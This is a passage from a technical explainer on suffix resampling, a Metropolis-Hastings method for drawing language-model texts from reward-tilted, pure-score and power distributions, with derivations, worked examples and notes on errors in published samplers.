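# Resampling the end of a text: suffix proposals for Metropolis-Hastings with language models

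## What suffix resampling does and why it is needed

Suffix resampling draws texts from a probability distribution that a language model cannot sample directly. It starts with a finished text, keeps an opening part of random length, has the model generate the rest again, and accepts or rejects the new text by comparing it with the old one. After enough repetitions, texts appear with the frequencies given by the chosen distribution. The accept-or-reject rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which began in statistical physics in 1953. Researchers have used suffix resampling to get better translations, improve answers to mathematics problems and study very unlikely outputs.

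A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text y = (y₁, …, yₙ) is the product of these conditional probabilities:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the notation leaves out. The final token yₙ marks the end of the text and is included in the length n. The base model is the model p whose distribution someone wants to reweight. Sampling from p itself is easy. Ancestral sampling draws y₁ from the first factor, y₂ from the second given y₁, and so on until the end token appears. Each run is independent of the others and yields the text y with probability exactly p(y).

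### Why a score on the finished text blocks left-to-right sampling

Often p is not the distribution one wants. In machine translation, for example, automatic metrics score the quality of a whole translation by comparing it with its source. *QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that these scores correlate well with human judgements, while the model's own probability correlates poorly. A natural approach is to start from the base model's distribution and multiply the weight of each text y by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the score, called the reward, and a small β means a strong preference for reward. This gives the target distribution π, which the sampler should reproduce.

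To draw from π one token at a time, one needs the next-token probabilities of π, and these differ from those of p:

π(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) = p(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) · V(y₁…yᵢ) / V(y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Here V of an opening is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over all the ways the base model might complete the text from that opening. The correction factor therefore measures how much the next token raises or lowers V. Computing V exactly is infeasible for a realistic model, because the reward is defined only for complete texts and there are too many of them to score. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to come, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible continuations. Some methods train an approximation to V, but suffix resampling doesn't need V at all because it only compares finished texts with one another.

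Generating many texts and keeping the one with the highest score would be simpler, but Faria and colleagues note that this text may score highest because of a flaw in the metric and be no better to a human reader, and that its quality cannot exceed that of the best candidate in the pool. This method also produces only one text, while their work aimed for a varied set of good ones.

### The three targets

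Most work with suffix resampling aims at one of three distributions. The first is the reward-tilted distribution described above:

π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The right-hand side gives relative weights, which an unknown constant Z scales into probabilities. This reward-tilted target also matters because it is the exact solution to the problem posed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. That method maximises the average of r(y)/β minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). A sampler that reaches the target therefore draws from the same distribution that perfect training would produce, without changing the model's weights.

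The second target, which Faria and colleagues used for their main experiments, drops the base model altogether:

π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/β)

This pure score target gives weight to every string of tokens, grammatical or not, and only the score separates a good translation from noise. Suppose that the score varies by at most 10 and that β is 1. The best text then outweighs the worst by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, while each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by 32,000. The weights define a distribution only if length is limited, because otherwise they add up to infinity. Even with a limit, nearly all of the probability may be on long gibberish unless β is small. A chain that gets its proposals from the base model will not reach that gibberish in any practical number of steps, so its output can look excellent without being a sample from the stated target.

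Faria and colleagues compared the two targets in a preliminary test on English and Russian. Quality was about the same, and the pure score gave slightly more diversity on average. This is consistent with the base model shaping the output through its proposals even when the target excludes it, though the comparison was not designed to check this.

The third target, the power distribution, uses no outside score:

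π(y) ∝ p(y)^α, with α above 1

If one text is three times as likely as another under the base model, it is 81 times as likely under the power distribution with α = 4. The power distribution is also a reward-tilted distribution with reward log p(y) and α = 1 + 1/β. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed it as a target for reasoning problems because they think much of what reinforcement learning adds is a sharpening of the base model's own distribution.

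Karan and Du prove that the power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token distribution to the power α and renormalises it. In an invented example, the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has one possible continuation and B has three equally likely ones, so each complete text starting with B has probability 0.2. At α = 2, the power distribution gives the text starting with A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the texts starting with B a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it starts with A 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so it starts with A only 31% of the time. It squares each branch's total probability without accounting for how that total divides among complete texts. (Karan and Du give a similar example. Its printed probabilities add up to 0.90, but their comparison still holds after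 rescaling.) The power distribution therefore has the same difficulty as the reward-tilted one, because the right probability for the next token depends on a sum over all completions.

### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

For all three targets, we can compute the relative weight of any finished text from p(y), r(y) or both, but the constant Z is infeasible to compute. Metropolis-Hastings needs only the relative weights. It builds a Markov chain, a random sequence of texts in which each text depends only on the one before it.

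Suppose the chain is at the text y. A proposal distribution q(y′ | y) generates a candidate y′. The algorithm moves to the candidate with the acceptance probability

A(y → y′) = min{ 1, [π(y′) · q(y | y′)] / [π(y) · q(y′ | y)] }

and otherwise keeps y and counts it again. Both π(y′) and π(y) contain 1/Z, so Z cancels. If proposals in the two directions were equally likely, the rule would accept every candidate with a higher weight, and would accept a candidate with half the weight half of the time. The q terms correct for lopsided proposals. Without them, texts that the proposal happens to generate often would be over-represented.

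This works because, once the chain has the target distribution π, it is as likely to be at a text y and move to a different text y′ as to be at y′ and move to y. The probability of being at y and moving to y′ is π(y) · q(y′ | y) · A(y → y′), which equals the smaller of π(y) · q(y′ | y) and π(y′) · q(y | y′). Swapping y and y′ leaves that expression unchanged, so the two probabilities are equal. This property, called detailed balance, makes π a stationary distribution, which means that each further step preserves it.

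To converge to π, a chain that preserves it must also be irreducible, meaning that it can get from any text to any other text of positive weight in a finite number of steps. It must also be aperiodic, meaning that it doesn't cycle through texts in a fixed rhythm. This is rarely a worry here because a proposal can reproduce the current text. Karan and Du, like Faria and colleagues, establish irreducibility by noting that the proposal sometimes discards the whole text, after which the model can generate any text. The argument assumes that the model gives every token some probability, so it can fail under a common setting that forbids all but the most likely tokens.

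The numbering of positions also matters. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that if resampling always keeps at least one element, the first element of the sequence can never change. In the procedure they print, that element is the first token after the prompt. Their prompt stops in the middle of the word "rhinoceros", so the model has almost no choice of first token and the restriction should have little effect. After an open-ended prompt, the same procedure would confine each chain to texts that begin with the same token as its initial text.

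A correct chain can still converge slowly. Its mixing time, the number of steps until its distribution is close to π from any starting text, can grow exponentially with the size of the problem if the proposal is badly chosen.

### One step on a translated sentence

Suffix resampling is Metropolis-Hastings with a proposal that keeps the start of the current text and regenerates the rest. Given a current text y of length n, it draws a cut point c, the number of opening tokens to keep, from 0 to n−1. The cut distribution λ(c; y) gives the probability of each c and is usually uniform, 1/n for every c. The model then generates a new suffix after the c kept tokens, called the prefix, ending with a new end token.

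In this example, the current translation of the German sentence "Der Zug nach Wien fährt heute später ab" is "The train to Vienna drives today later." Each word counts as one token, as do the full stop and the end token, so n is 9. The target is the reward-tilted distribution with β = 0.1. The scores below are invented.

1. Draw the cut point. Each value from 0 to 8 has probability 1/9. Say that c = 4.
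2. Keep the prefix "The train to Vienna" and drop everything after it.
3. Generate a new suffix from the model. It produces "leaves later today", a full stop and the end token, so the candidate also has length 9.
4. Score the candidate. The metric gave the old translation 0.55 and gives the new one 0.80.
5. Accept or reject. For this target the base model's probabilities cancel, and with equal lengths and a uniform cut distribution the ratio is exp((0.80 − 0.55)/0.1), about 12. That is above 1, so the chain moves to the new translation for certain.

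On the next step, c is 5. The model continues "The train to Vienna leaves" with "late today", which changes the meaning slightly, and the score falls to 0.73. The ratio is now exp(−0.7), or 0.50. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.83, so it rejects the candidate and records "The train to Vienna leaves later today" a second time. The repeats matter because a text's share of the sample depends partly on how many steps the chain stays on it. Faria and colleagues state the rule correctly in their text, but their printed algorithm advances its counter only after an acceptance, so a literal implementation would omit the repeats.

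β controls how readily the chain accepts such drops in score. The chain would have accepted the same drop with probability 0.93 at β = 1 and 0.0009 at β = 0.01. The cut point c controls how much of the sentence the model regenerates. If c had been 8, the model would have regenerated only the end token and almost certainly reproduced the sentence. If c had been 0, it would have regenerated the whole sentence, and a sampler that always sets c = 0 does whole-response resampling.

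### Why one-token edits did badly

Before QUEST, Metropolis-Hastings samplers for text mostly changed one word at a time. They picked a position and replaced its word with either a random word or a draw from the target's distribution for that position given the other words. The second option takes a lot of computation because the program must evaluate the target on a complete text for each candidate word.

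Small edits also make it hard to move from one good sentence to another. To turn "today later" into "later today" by replacing one word at a time, the chain has to pass through "later later" or "today today". If the intermediate sentence scores 0.3 lower, β is 0.1, and the forward and backward edits are equally likely, the chain accepts it about 5% of the time. The problem is worse in languages with more agreement between words than English, where changing a noun may require changing its adjective and verb too.

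Faria and colleagues tested this on a single randomly chosen example, translated from English into Russian by ALMA-7B, a translation model with seven billion parameters. They generated 25,000 hypotheses to compare three schemes: one-token edits chosen uniformly, one-token edits drawn from the full conditional distribution, and regenerated suffixes. Both kinds of one-token edit almost always lowered the reward below that of the starting translation, while about half of the regenerated suffixes raised it. One likely reason is that the candidate words for the conditional edits were those the model favoured given the words to the left, but a replacement in mid-sentence must also fit the words to the right. A regenerated suffix avoids this problem because no old words follow it.

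The test shows convincingly that one-token edits fail, but only for one sentence. The figure of one half for suffix resampling is about what we should expect if the starting translation is an ordinary draw from the model. The old and new suffixes then come from the same distribution given the same prefix, so by symmetry the new one should have the higher reward about half the time. After a hundred steps toward higher reward, the chain's current text has been selected for its high reward, and a fresh suffix will improve on it much less often. The experiment therefore shows that suffix resampling makes quick progress from a typical start, but not how well it works later.

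### Where the method comes from

The closest precursor to suffix resampling is transition path sampling, which chemical physicists developed in the late 1990s to study rare molecular events such as reactions. It samples trajectories, each a sequence of snapshots of a molecular system as it passes from one stable state to another. *A one-way shooting algorithm for transition path sampling of asymmetric barriers* (Brotzakis and Bolhuis, 2016) describes the original "shooting" move, in which the program picks a random snapshot, alters the momenta slightly, and runs the dynamics forward and backward from there. The program can keep the new path only if it still connects the two states.

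One-way shooting is closer to what happens with text. It keeps the chosen snapshot and the path on one side of it, and reruns the dynamics on the other side, where randomness makes the new part different. Suffix resampling is a one-way shot that always goes forward, because the model generates from left to right. Some consequences of one-way shooting therefore carry over to text. When paths can vary in length and the shooting point is chosen uniformly, the acceptance rule for paths contains the ratio of the old length to the new. The rule for texts contains the same ratio when the cut point is chosen uniformly. Brotzakis and Bolhuis also note that one-way shooting needs more accepted shots before a path shares nothing with the original.

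Work on transition path sampling shows that choosing cut points cleverly can lead to errors in the acceptance rule. In 2016, Brotzakis and Bolhuis introduced "spring shooting", in which each shooting point depends on the previous one, and derived an acceptance rule without the length ratio. In *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling* (2024), Falkner, Coretti and colleagues, including Bolhuis, treated the path and the shooting point together as the state of the chain. They found that spring shooting and another published method, flexible-length aimless shooting, needed amended acceptance criteria.

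A related move in polymer simulation, configurational-bias Monte Carlo, cuts a chain molecule at some point and regrows the rest piece by piece, with an acceptance rule that corrects for the bias in the regrowth. *Elaborating Transition Interface Sampling Methods*, by van Erp and Bolhuis, applied this idea to path sampling by introducing configurational-bias shooting moves. There is a similar method in probabilistic programming, where a program that makes random choices defines a distribution. In 2011, Wingate and colleagues changed one recorded choice and reran the program, reusing later choices where they still applied, whereas suffix resampling discards all the later choices.

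QUEST brought the suffix move to large language models for translation in 2024. Over 128 steps per source text, it gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than ancestral sampling in six of eight combinations of model and language direction. It also more often found translations that were absent from a pool of 512 independent draws, which is some evidence that the chain reaches good texts the base model seldom produces on its own. QUEST was slower, however, because each step has to wait for the one before. It took about six hours on one graphics processor for 2,000 source texts, compared with one hour for ancestral sampling with the same number of samples.

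In October 2025 Karan and Du applied suffix resampling to the power distribution, building the text in stages. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-answer accuracy rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, so the new sampler accounts for only about six of the 25 points gained. It used an estimated nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

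Dorman and colleagues then connected these lines of work by classing QUEST as transition path sampling and Karan and Du's method as directly analogous to shooting. They used the approach to bias a small model trained on children's stories towards text that is unusually hard to read, rather than towards better text. From the biased samples, they estimated the probability of completions too rare to appear in millions of ordinary samples.

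## Computing the acceptance probability

The acceptance rule for suffix resampling multiplies three ratios: one for the target, one for the choice of cut point and one for the generation of the suffix. For some combinations of target and proposal, most of the terms cancel, and the program only has to compare two scores and two lengths. Other combinations require the model's probability for every regenerated token. A program that leaves out one of the ratios still runs and produces fluent text, but samples from the wrong distribution.

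### The rule for a given cut

The current text y has length n, and the program draws the cut point c with probability λ(c; y). A model g then generates the new suffix. This model is often the base model p, but it can also be p at a lower temperature or a different model. We write g(new | prefix) for the probability that g generates exactly this suffix, including the end token, after the c kept tokens. The candidate y′ has length n′.

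The probability of drawing c and then generating y′ is

λ(c; y) · g(new | prefix)

To return from y′ to y by the same route, the chain would have to draw the same c and regenerate the old suffix, which has probability

λ(c; y′) · g(old | prefix)

The prefix is the same in both directions. Metropolis-Hastings weights each route by the target probability of the text where it starts and takes the ratio:

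R = [π(y′) / π(y)] · [λ(c; y′) / λ(c; y)] · [g(old | prefix) / g(new | prefix)]

The acceptance probability is min{1, R}. Dorman and colleagues derive the rule in this general form. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) give the version for the power distribution in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, which modifies Karan and Du's sampler to draw some cut points more often than others.

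The last ratio counts against a suffix that g finds likely, which offsets how often g proposes it.

### Why one cut at a time is enough

The general Metropolis-Hastings rule uses q(y′ | y), the total probability of proposing y′ from y. Several cuts can lead to the same candidate. In the translation example, the chain moved from "The train to Vienna drives today later" to "The train to Vienna leaves later today" with c = 4. The model could have produced the same sentence with c = 0, 1, 2 or 3 by writing some or all of the first four words again. q sums over all five cuts, while R uses only the cut that the program drew.

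The rule is still correct, because the earlier argument for detailed balance also works for a single cut. Once the chain has the distribution π, the probability that it is at y, draws c and moves to y′ is the smaller of

π(y) · λ(c; y) · g(new | prefix) and π(y′) · λ(c; y′) · g(old | prefix)

Swapping y and y′ only exchanges these two quantities, so moves through cut c happen equally often in both directions. The total rate of moves in each direction is the sum over all cuts that connect y and y′, so the totals are also equal and detailed balance holds for the whole chain.

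Summing over cuts inside the rule would also be valid, and it would never accept less often, because the smaller of two sums is at least as large as the sum of the smaller terms. In practice it usually gains nothing. Any tokens that the old and new suffixes share before they first differ have the same probability in both, so they cancel. The suffix ratio therefore equals g(y)/g(y′), the ratio for the complete texts, for every cut that could have produced the move. With uniform cuts the λ ratio doesn't depend on c either, so the two rules coincide (an argument worked out here). Because the suffix ratio equals the ratio for the complete texts, a program can store one log probability per text and never has to score a suffix separately.

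### Reward-tilted target: the model cancels

Take π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) and let the base model itself write the suffixes. Because the two texts share a prefix, the target ratio is

π(y′)/π(y) = exp((r′ − r)/β) · p(new | prefix) / p(old | prefix)

where r and r′ are the scores of the old and new texts. The suffix ratio is p(old | prefix)/p(new | prefix), exactly the inverse of the model terms in the target ratio. With uniform cuts the λ ratio is (1/n′)/(1/n), or n/n′. The acceptance probability becomes

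min{1, exp((r′ − r)/β) · n/n′}

Suppose the current translation scores 0.40 and has 12 tokens, the candidate scores 0.38 and has 15 tokens, and β is 0.1. The scores contribute a factor of exp(−0.2) = 0.819 and the lengths a factor of 12/15 = 0.8, so the chain accepts the candidate with probability 0.655. For the reverse move, the ratio is 1.53, so the chain always accepts.

The acceptance probability includes the length ratio because a longer text has more cut points, so each is less likely to be drawn. Suppose a model answers a question either with nothing, so that the text is only the end token (n = 1), or with "Yes" and the end token (n = 2). Both answers have probability 1/2 and the same score, so the target also gives each probability 1/2. From the empty answer, the only possible cut is c = 0, and the model proposes "Yes" with probability 1/2. From "Yes", the chain proposes the empty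 answer only if it draws c = 0 (probability 1/2) and the model then writes nothing (probability 1/2), so the probability of this move is 1/4. If the chain accepted every proposal, it would spend two thirds of its steps on "Yes". The length ratio halves the acceptance probability of the move to "Yes", so both moves have probability 1/4 and the chain spends half its steps on each answer.

Dorman and colleagues include the factor n/n′ in their derivation but omit it from the printed algorithm. This doesn't affect their experiments, because every completion has exactly 100 tokens and the factor is always 1. The printed algorithm is incorrect when texts can end at different lengths.

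### Pure score target: suffix probabilities and a length cap

When the target is π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/β), it contains no model terms for the suffix ratio to cancel. With uniform cuts,

R = exp((r′ − r)/β) · [g(old | prefix) / g(new | prefix)] · n/n′

If g gives the old suffix in the same two translations a log probability of −9 and the new one −7 (all logarithms here are natural), the extra factor is e⁻² = 0.135, and the acceptance probability falls from 0.655 to 0.09. At β = 0.1, the candidate's score would have to be another 0.2 higher to offset its higher probability under g. Because the target does not depend on the base model, the acceptance rule has to correct for the model generating some strings more often than others.

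The chain can therefore get stuck on odd texts. If it accepts a translation whose log probability is 15 below that of equally good alternatives, it will accept one of those alternatives about once in 3 million proposals. The risk grows with suffix length, because the log probabilities of longer suffixes vary more.

The pure score target also needs the length limit mentioned earlier. If the score has a lower bound, every text has a weight of at least exp(minimum/β), so the sum over texts of unlimited length is infinite for every β. The reward-tilted target has a finite sum if the score has an upper bound, because the probabilities p(y) add up to at most 1.

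Faria and colleagues define their target over strings of every finite length and clamp the quality scores to avoid numerical overflow, so the target's normalizing sum diverges. A Metropolis-Hastings program still runs normally because it computes only ratios, which are all finite. The fix is to set a maximum length N and reject any candidate that has not produced its end token by that length.

The divergence also complicates a validation that Faria and colleagues ran on a toy summarisation problem with a known reward. The reward depended only on the length of the summary and peaked around 7.5 tokens. Their formula gives the same minimum reward to every summary of 16 tokens or more, so infinitely many summaries have the same positive weight. Faria and colleagues report that QUEST matched the true distribution of rewards better than ancestral sampling or reweighted ancestral samples. But the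 reference distribution cannot have been the pure score target over all strings, so the test supports that target less strongly than it appears to.

### Power target: a difference of entropies

For π(y) ∝ p(y)^α, the base model could again write the suffixes. The rule would then be

R = [p(new | prefix) / p(old | prefix)]^(α−1) · n/n′

At α = 4, a candidate whose log probability is lower by 2 would have an acceptance probability of e⁻⁶, or 0.0025, at equal length. Zhou and colleagues, following Karan and Du, instead generate suffixes at temperature 1/α. At each position, such a proposal draws the token v with probability

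g(v | tokens so far) = p(v | tokens so far)^α / Z

where Z is the sum of p(u | tokens so far)^α over all tokens u in the vocabulary. The numerators multiply to p(suffix | prefix)^α, which is exactly what the target contributes. They cancel, and only the values of Z remain:

R = (product of Z along the new suffix) / (product of Z along the old suffix)

for texts of equal length. The Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how uncertain the next token is, equals −log(Z)/(α − 1). It is zero when one token is certain and log k when k tokens are equally likely. Writing H(old) and H(new) for the sums of this entropy along the two suffixes gives

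R = exp((α − 1) · [H(old) − H(new)])

and with uniform cuts and texts of different lengths, the factor n/n′ comes back. (The entropy form is worked out here from Karan and Du's definition of the proposal.) The rule favours suffixes along which the model was sure of what came next. It makes no direct difference which token the proposal drew at an uncertain position. The draw matters only through the positions it leads to.

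For example, let α = 4. A position where two tokens are equally likely (an even choice) has Z = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 1/8, so each additional even choice in the new suffix divides R by eight. A position with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has Z = 0.656. Suppose the old suffix has two even choices and one 90-to-10 choice, the new suffix has three even choices, and all other positions are certain. The summed entropies are then 1.53 for the old suffix and 2.08 for the new one, so R = exp(3 × (−0.55)) = 0.19.

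In the earlier example with α = 2, low-temperature sampling produces texts that start with A 31% of the time, and the formula corrects this. The second position has a Rényi entropy of log 3 after B, which has three equally likely continuations, and zero after A. A chain that resamples the whole text therefore always accepts a move from B to A and accepts a move from A to B with probability 1/3. Moves in the two directions balance when the text starts with A 57% of the time, which matches the power distribution.

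Zhou and colleagues use the same construction to prove that the two distributions can be almost entirely disjoint. Suppose B is three times as likely as A under the base model, but B splits evenly into 100 continuations while A has only one. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling starts with A about 1% of the time, while the power distribution starts with A more than 99.99% of the time. The odds of A relative to B differ between the two distributions by a factor of 100³, which equals exp((α − 1) · log 100).

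The formula also means that the power distribution is a tilt of the low-temperature model, with the negative summed entropy as the reward. If every text had the same summed entropy, low-temperature sampling would draw from the power distribution exactly, and the chain would accept every proposal of the same length as the current text.

### Cut points with unequal weights

Nothing requires the cuts to be uniform. A program might give a weight w_c to each possible cut and draw c with probability

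λ(c; y) = w_c / W(y)

where W(y) is the sum of the weights over all n cut points of y. Uniform cuts have w_c = 1 for every c and W(y) = n. A program that cuts only at the start of a line sets w_c = 1 when the last kept token is a line break (or when c = 0) and w_c = 0 otherwise, so that W(y) is the number of lines.

If the program computes w_c from the c kept tokens alone, then w_c has the same value in y and y′, because both begin with those tokens. It cancels, and the correction is

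λ(c; y′) / λ(c; y) = W(y) / W(y′)

A move from an answer with 8 lines to one with 10 has a factor of 0.8. The weights that Zhou and colleagues derive from the model's uncertainty also satisfy the condition, because the uncertainty about the next token depends only on the tokens before it.

A program that cuts only at word boundaries can easily violate the condition by accident. Many vocabularies mark the start of a word with a space at the front of the token, so whether a position is a word boundary depends on the token after the cut, which the proposal replaces. If the program cuts before a new word and the new suffix begins with a token that continues the previous word, that cut is not available in y′, so λ(c; y′) is zero and the program has to reject the candidate. The same can happen when the cut distribution depends on relative position. If the program cuts only in the second half of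 a text, it may cut a 10-token text after 6 tokens and get a 20-token candidate, in which that cut lies in the first half. The shortcut W(y)/W(y′) does not hold for such distributions, so the program must evaluate both values of λ at the cut it drew.

With a maximum length N, the program can also avoid the length correction by drawing c uniformly from 0 to N − 1, whatever the current length n. If c is n or more, it generates nothing and counts the current text again. Every cut then has probability 1/N in every text, and the λ ratio is 1. These idle steps are more frequent for short texts, and they replace the correction without generating any tokens (worked out here). A program that pads every answer to the same length behaves the same way. Karan and Du's printed algorithm has no length factor because all the texts it compares have the same length. If answers can end early, a program that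 follows it has to either count idle steps in this way or restore the factor n/n′.

### One number per text

When the weights depend only on the prefix, the whole rule reduces to a comparison of two numbers. Write π̃(y) for the weight of a text before normalisation, such as p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and define

s(y) = log π̃(y) − log g(y) − log W(y)

The acceptance probability is then min{1, exp(s(y′) − s(y))}. The program computes s once for each new text and keeps it while the chain stays at that text. The following table gives s for uniform cuts, where H_α(y) is the Rényi entropy summed over the whole text.

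| Target | Suffixes come from | s(y) | Needed from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-tilted | base model, unchanged | r/β − log n | completions only |
| Reward-tilted | another model or temperature, g | r/β + log p(y) − log g(y) − log n | log probability of each token under p and g |
| Pure score | any g | r/β − log g(y) − log n | log probability of each token under g |
| Power | base model, unchanged | (α − 1) · log p(y) − log n | log probability of each token under p |
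| Power | base model at temperature 1/α | −(α − 1) · H_α(y) − log n | Z at every position |

The program should work with these logarithms throughout and compare s(y′) − s(y) with the logarithm of its random number. Zhou and colleagues allow answers of up to 3,072 tokens on MATH500. If an answer of that length has an average log probability of −0.3 per token, its weight at α = 4 is about e⁻³⁶⁸⁶. Double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about e⁻⁷⁴⁵ to zero, so a direct calculation would divide zero by zero.

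### What a chain samples when a factor is missing

The same notation shows what happens when the program gets s wrong. Suppose that it accepts with probability min{1, exp(t(y′) − t(y))} for some function t of the text, while it draws its cuts with weights w_c and its suffixes from g. The chain then has the stationary distribution

μ(y) ∝ exp(t(y)) · g(y) · W(y)

provided that these weights have a finite sum. To check this, multiply μ(y) by the probability of drawing c, generating the new suffix and accepting it. The factor W(y) cancels, and what remains is

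w_c · g(prefix) · g(old | prefix) · g(new | prefix) · min{exp(t(y)), exp(t(y′))}

which is the same for the move from y′ to y. (Both the formula and the proof are worked out here.) If t is the correct s, the formula gives back π. If t leaves out the term −log W(y), the chain samples π(y) · W(y).

With uniform cuts, a program that omits the correction therefore over-represents long texts in proportion to their length. The effect is modest for translations of one sentence. If the target gives equal probability to a version of 12 tokens and one of 15, the chain produces them 44% and 56% of the time. The effect can be severe for reasoning problems. If half of the target's probability is on answers of 200 tokens and half on answers of 2,000, the chain will be at a long answer 91% of the time. When the target is reward-tilted, omitting the correction is equivalent to adding a bonus of β · log n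 to the reward. At β = 0.1, doubling the length of a text then adds 0.07 to its reward. Someone who notices the longer outputs could easily attribute them to the reward model.

When the weights are unequal, the omission favours texts with a large total weight, whatever the weights measure. Zhou and colleagues state that the λ ratio keeps the power distribution stationary for their sampler.

Changing the temperature causes an error that is harder to notice. Suppose the target is the reward-tilted distribution of the base model, but the program generates suffixes at temperature 0.8 and still uses the short rule exp((r′ − r)/β) · n/n′. The formula gives μ(y) ∝ g(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where g is the model at temperature 0.8. The chain therefore samples correctly from the reward-tilted distribution of a sharper base model than the intended one. That may be a good target, but it is not the exact solution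 to the reinforcement learning problem for the original model. Faria and colleagues sampled from the proposal at temperature 0.8 in their QUEST experiments. If their comparison of the two targets combined that temperature with the short rule, it compared the pure score with a tilt of the sharpened model.

For the pure score target, the acceptance rule needs log probabilities at the temperature that produced the suffix. A programmer has to check whether the inference library reports these or the unscaled ones. If the suffixes come from the scaled distribution g but the log probabilities come from the unscaled distribution p, the chain samples texts in proportion to exp(r(y)/β) · g(y)/p(y). At temperature 0.8, the extra factor g(y)/p(y) generally favours texts that the model finds likely, so the error could make the output read better while moving it away from the stated target. Settings that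 exclude unlikely tokens have a similar effect unless the program uses the renormalised probabilities.

### Counting the end token

The end token counts as part of the text, both in the number of cut points and in the probabilities. Suppose a program draws c from 0 to n − 1 but uses the number of visible tokens, n − 1, in its length ratio. By the same formula, it samples texts in proportion to π(y) · n/(n − 1). The extra factor raises the weight of a 100-token text by about 1%, but it doubles the weight of a one-word answer.

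If a programmer excludes the cut just before the end token because it usually reproduces the same text, the weights depend on the token after the cut as well as the prefix. When the new suffix is only an end token, the cut that produced it is excluded in the new text, so the program has to reject the candidate.

Leaving the end token out of the log probabilities also changes the target. In the pure score case, the chain samples π(y) multiplied by the probability that g would end the text where it does. This favours texts with a natural ending, which may be welcome but is not what the formula specifies. The effect is the opposite in the power case with proposals at temperature 1/α, where the chain samples π(y)/Z, with Z taken at the final position. At α = 4, a text that ends where the model was evenly split between stopping and one other token gets eight times its proper weight.

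### How much access to the model each target needs

The reward-tilted target with base-model proposals is the only case in the table that needs no log probabilities. Faria and colleagues point out that it therefore works without access to the model's weights, and Dorman and colleagues propose using it to study rare outputs of commercial models through their ordinary interfaces. The interface must still continue the text from exactly the tokens the program kept. If the program sends the prefix as plain text, the service may tokenize it differently, and then the new suffix comes from a slightly different distribution and the cancellation is only approximate.

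The pure score target needs the log probability of each token in the suffix, which some interfaces report. The power target at temperature 1/α also needs Z, which is a sum over the entire vocabulary. If an interface reports only the most likely tokens, the sum over those is usually close enough, because raising small probabilities to the power α makes them negligible. For example, if the omitted tokens have a combined probability of 0.05 and none exceeds 0.005, they add at most 0.05 × 0.005³, or about 6 × 10⁻⁹, to Z at α = 4.

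Dorman and colleagues suggest several other proposals that give up the cancellation in exchange for better candidates: the same model with a prompt altered to make the desired outputs more common, a smaller model that needs less computation, or a model fine-tuned toward the target. All of these require both log g(y) and log p(y), with p scored under the original prompt. The large model can compute log p(y) quickly. A small model needs one call per token to write a candidate of several hundred tokens, but the large model can then score them all in a single call because the tokens are already known.

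## How the cut point trades acceptance against the size of the change

The chain usually rejects proposals that cut near the start of a text and replace most of it. It accepts most proposals that cut near the end, where only a few tokens can change. A simple model of how reward varies among suffixes quantifies this trade-off. The model describes a single step of a chain that has already reached its target distribution, and does not cover how long the chain takes to replace the opening of a text.

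### A model in which reward adds up over tokens

Suppose that all texts have the same length and that the reward is a sum of token contributions, which are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the base model. The target is the reward-tilted distribution and the base model generates the suffixes, so the acceptance probability is min{1, exp((r′ − r)/β)}.

When the base model writes a suffix of L tokens, the suffix's total reward has mean m and variance Lσ². Tilting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) raises its mean by the variance divided by β and leaves the variance unchanged, as *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) derives for the rewards of whole responses. The suffix's reward therefore has mean m + Lσ²/β in the target distribution. Because the old suffix comes from the target and the new one from the base model, the new one scores lower by Lσ²/β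 on average.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the tilted and base distributions of the suffix is

D = Lσ²/(2β²)

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The logarithm of the acceptance ratio, (r′ − r)/β, has a normal distribution with mean −2D and variance 4D. Averaging the acceptance probability over that distribution gives

average acceptance = 2Φ(−√D)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Half of this comes from new suffixes that score higher, which the chain always accepts, and half from lower-scoring ones that it accepts anyway. The halves are equal because, once the chain has reached its target, detailed balance requires as many moves down in reward as up.

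The following table uses σ/β = 0.2, so one token's contribution typically varies by a fifth of β. The last column is the suffix length multiplied by the acceptance rate.

| Suffix length L | D (nats) | Average acceptance | Accepted tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.16 | 15.7 |
| 71 | 1.42 | 0.23 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 15.9 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
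| 1 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.9 |

At 100 tokens, the new suffix scores 4β lower than the old one on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8β, and it scores higher in only 8% of proposals. Because D depends on the square of β, a stronger preference for reward lowers acceptance proportionally more for long suffixes. Halving β, which strengthens the preference for reward, lowers average acceptance from 0.65 to 0.37 for 10 tokens and from 0.16 to 0.005 for 100 tokens.

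These rates apply only at equilibrium. On the first step, when the old text is usually an ordinary draw from the base model, the acceptance for a 100-token suffix is 0.63, four times the equilibrium rate. Measuring acceptance over the first few steps will therefore overestimate the equilibrium rate.

### Accepted tokens per step peak at an acceptance of 0.234

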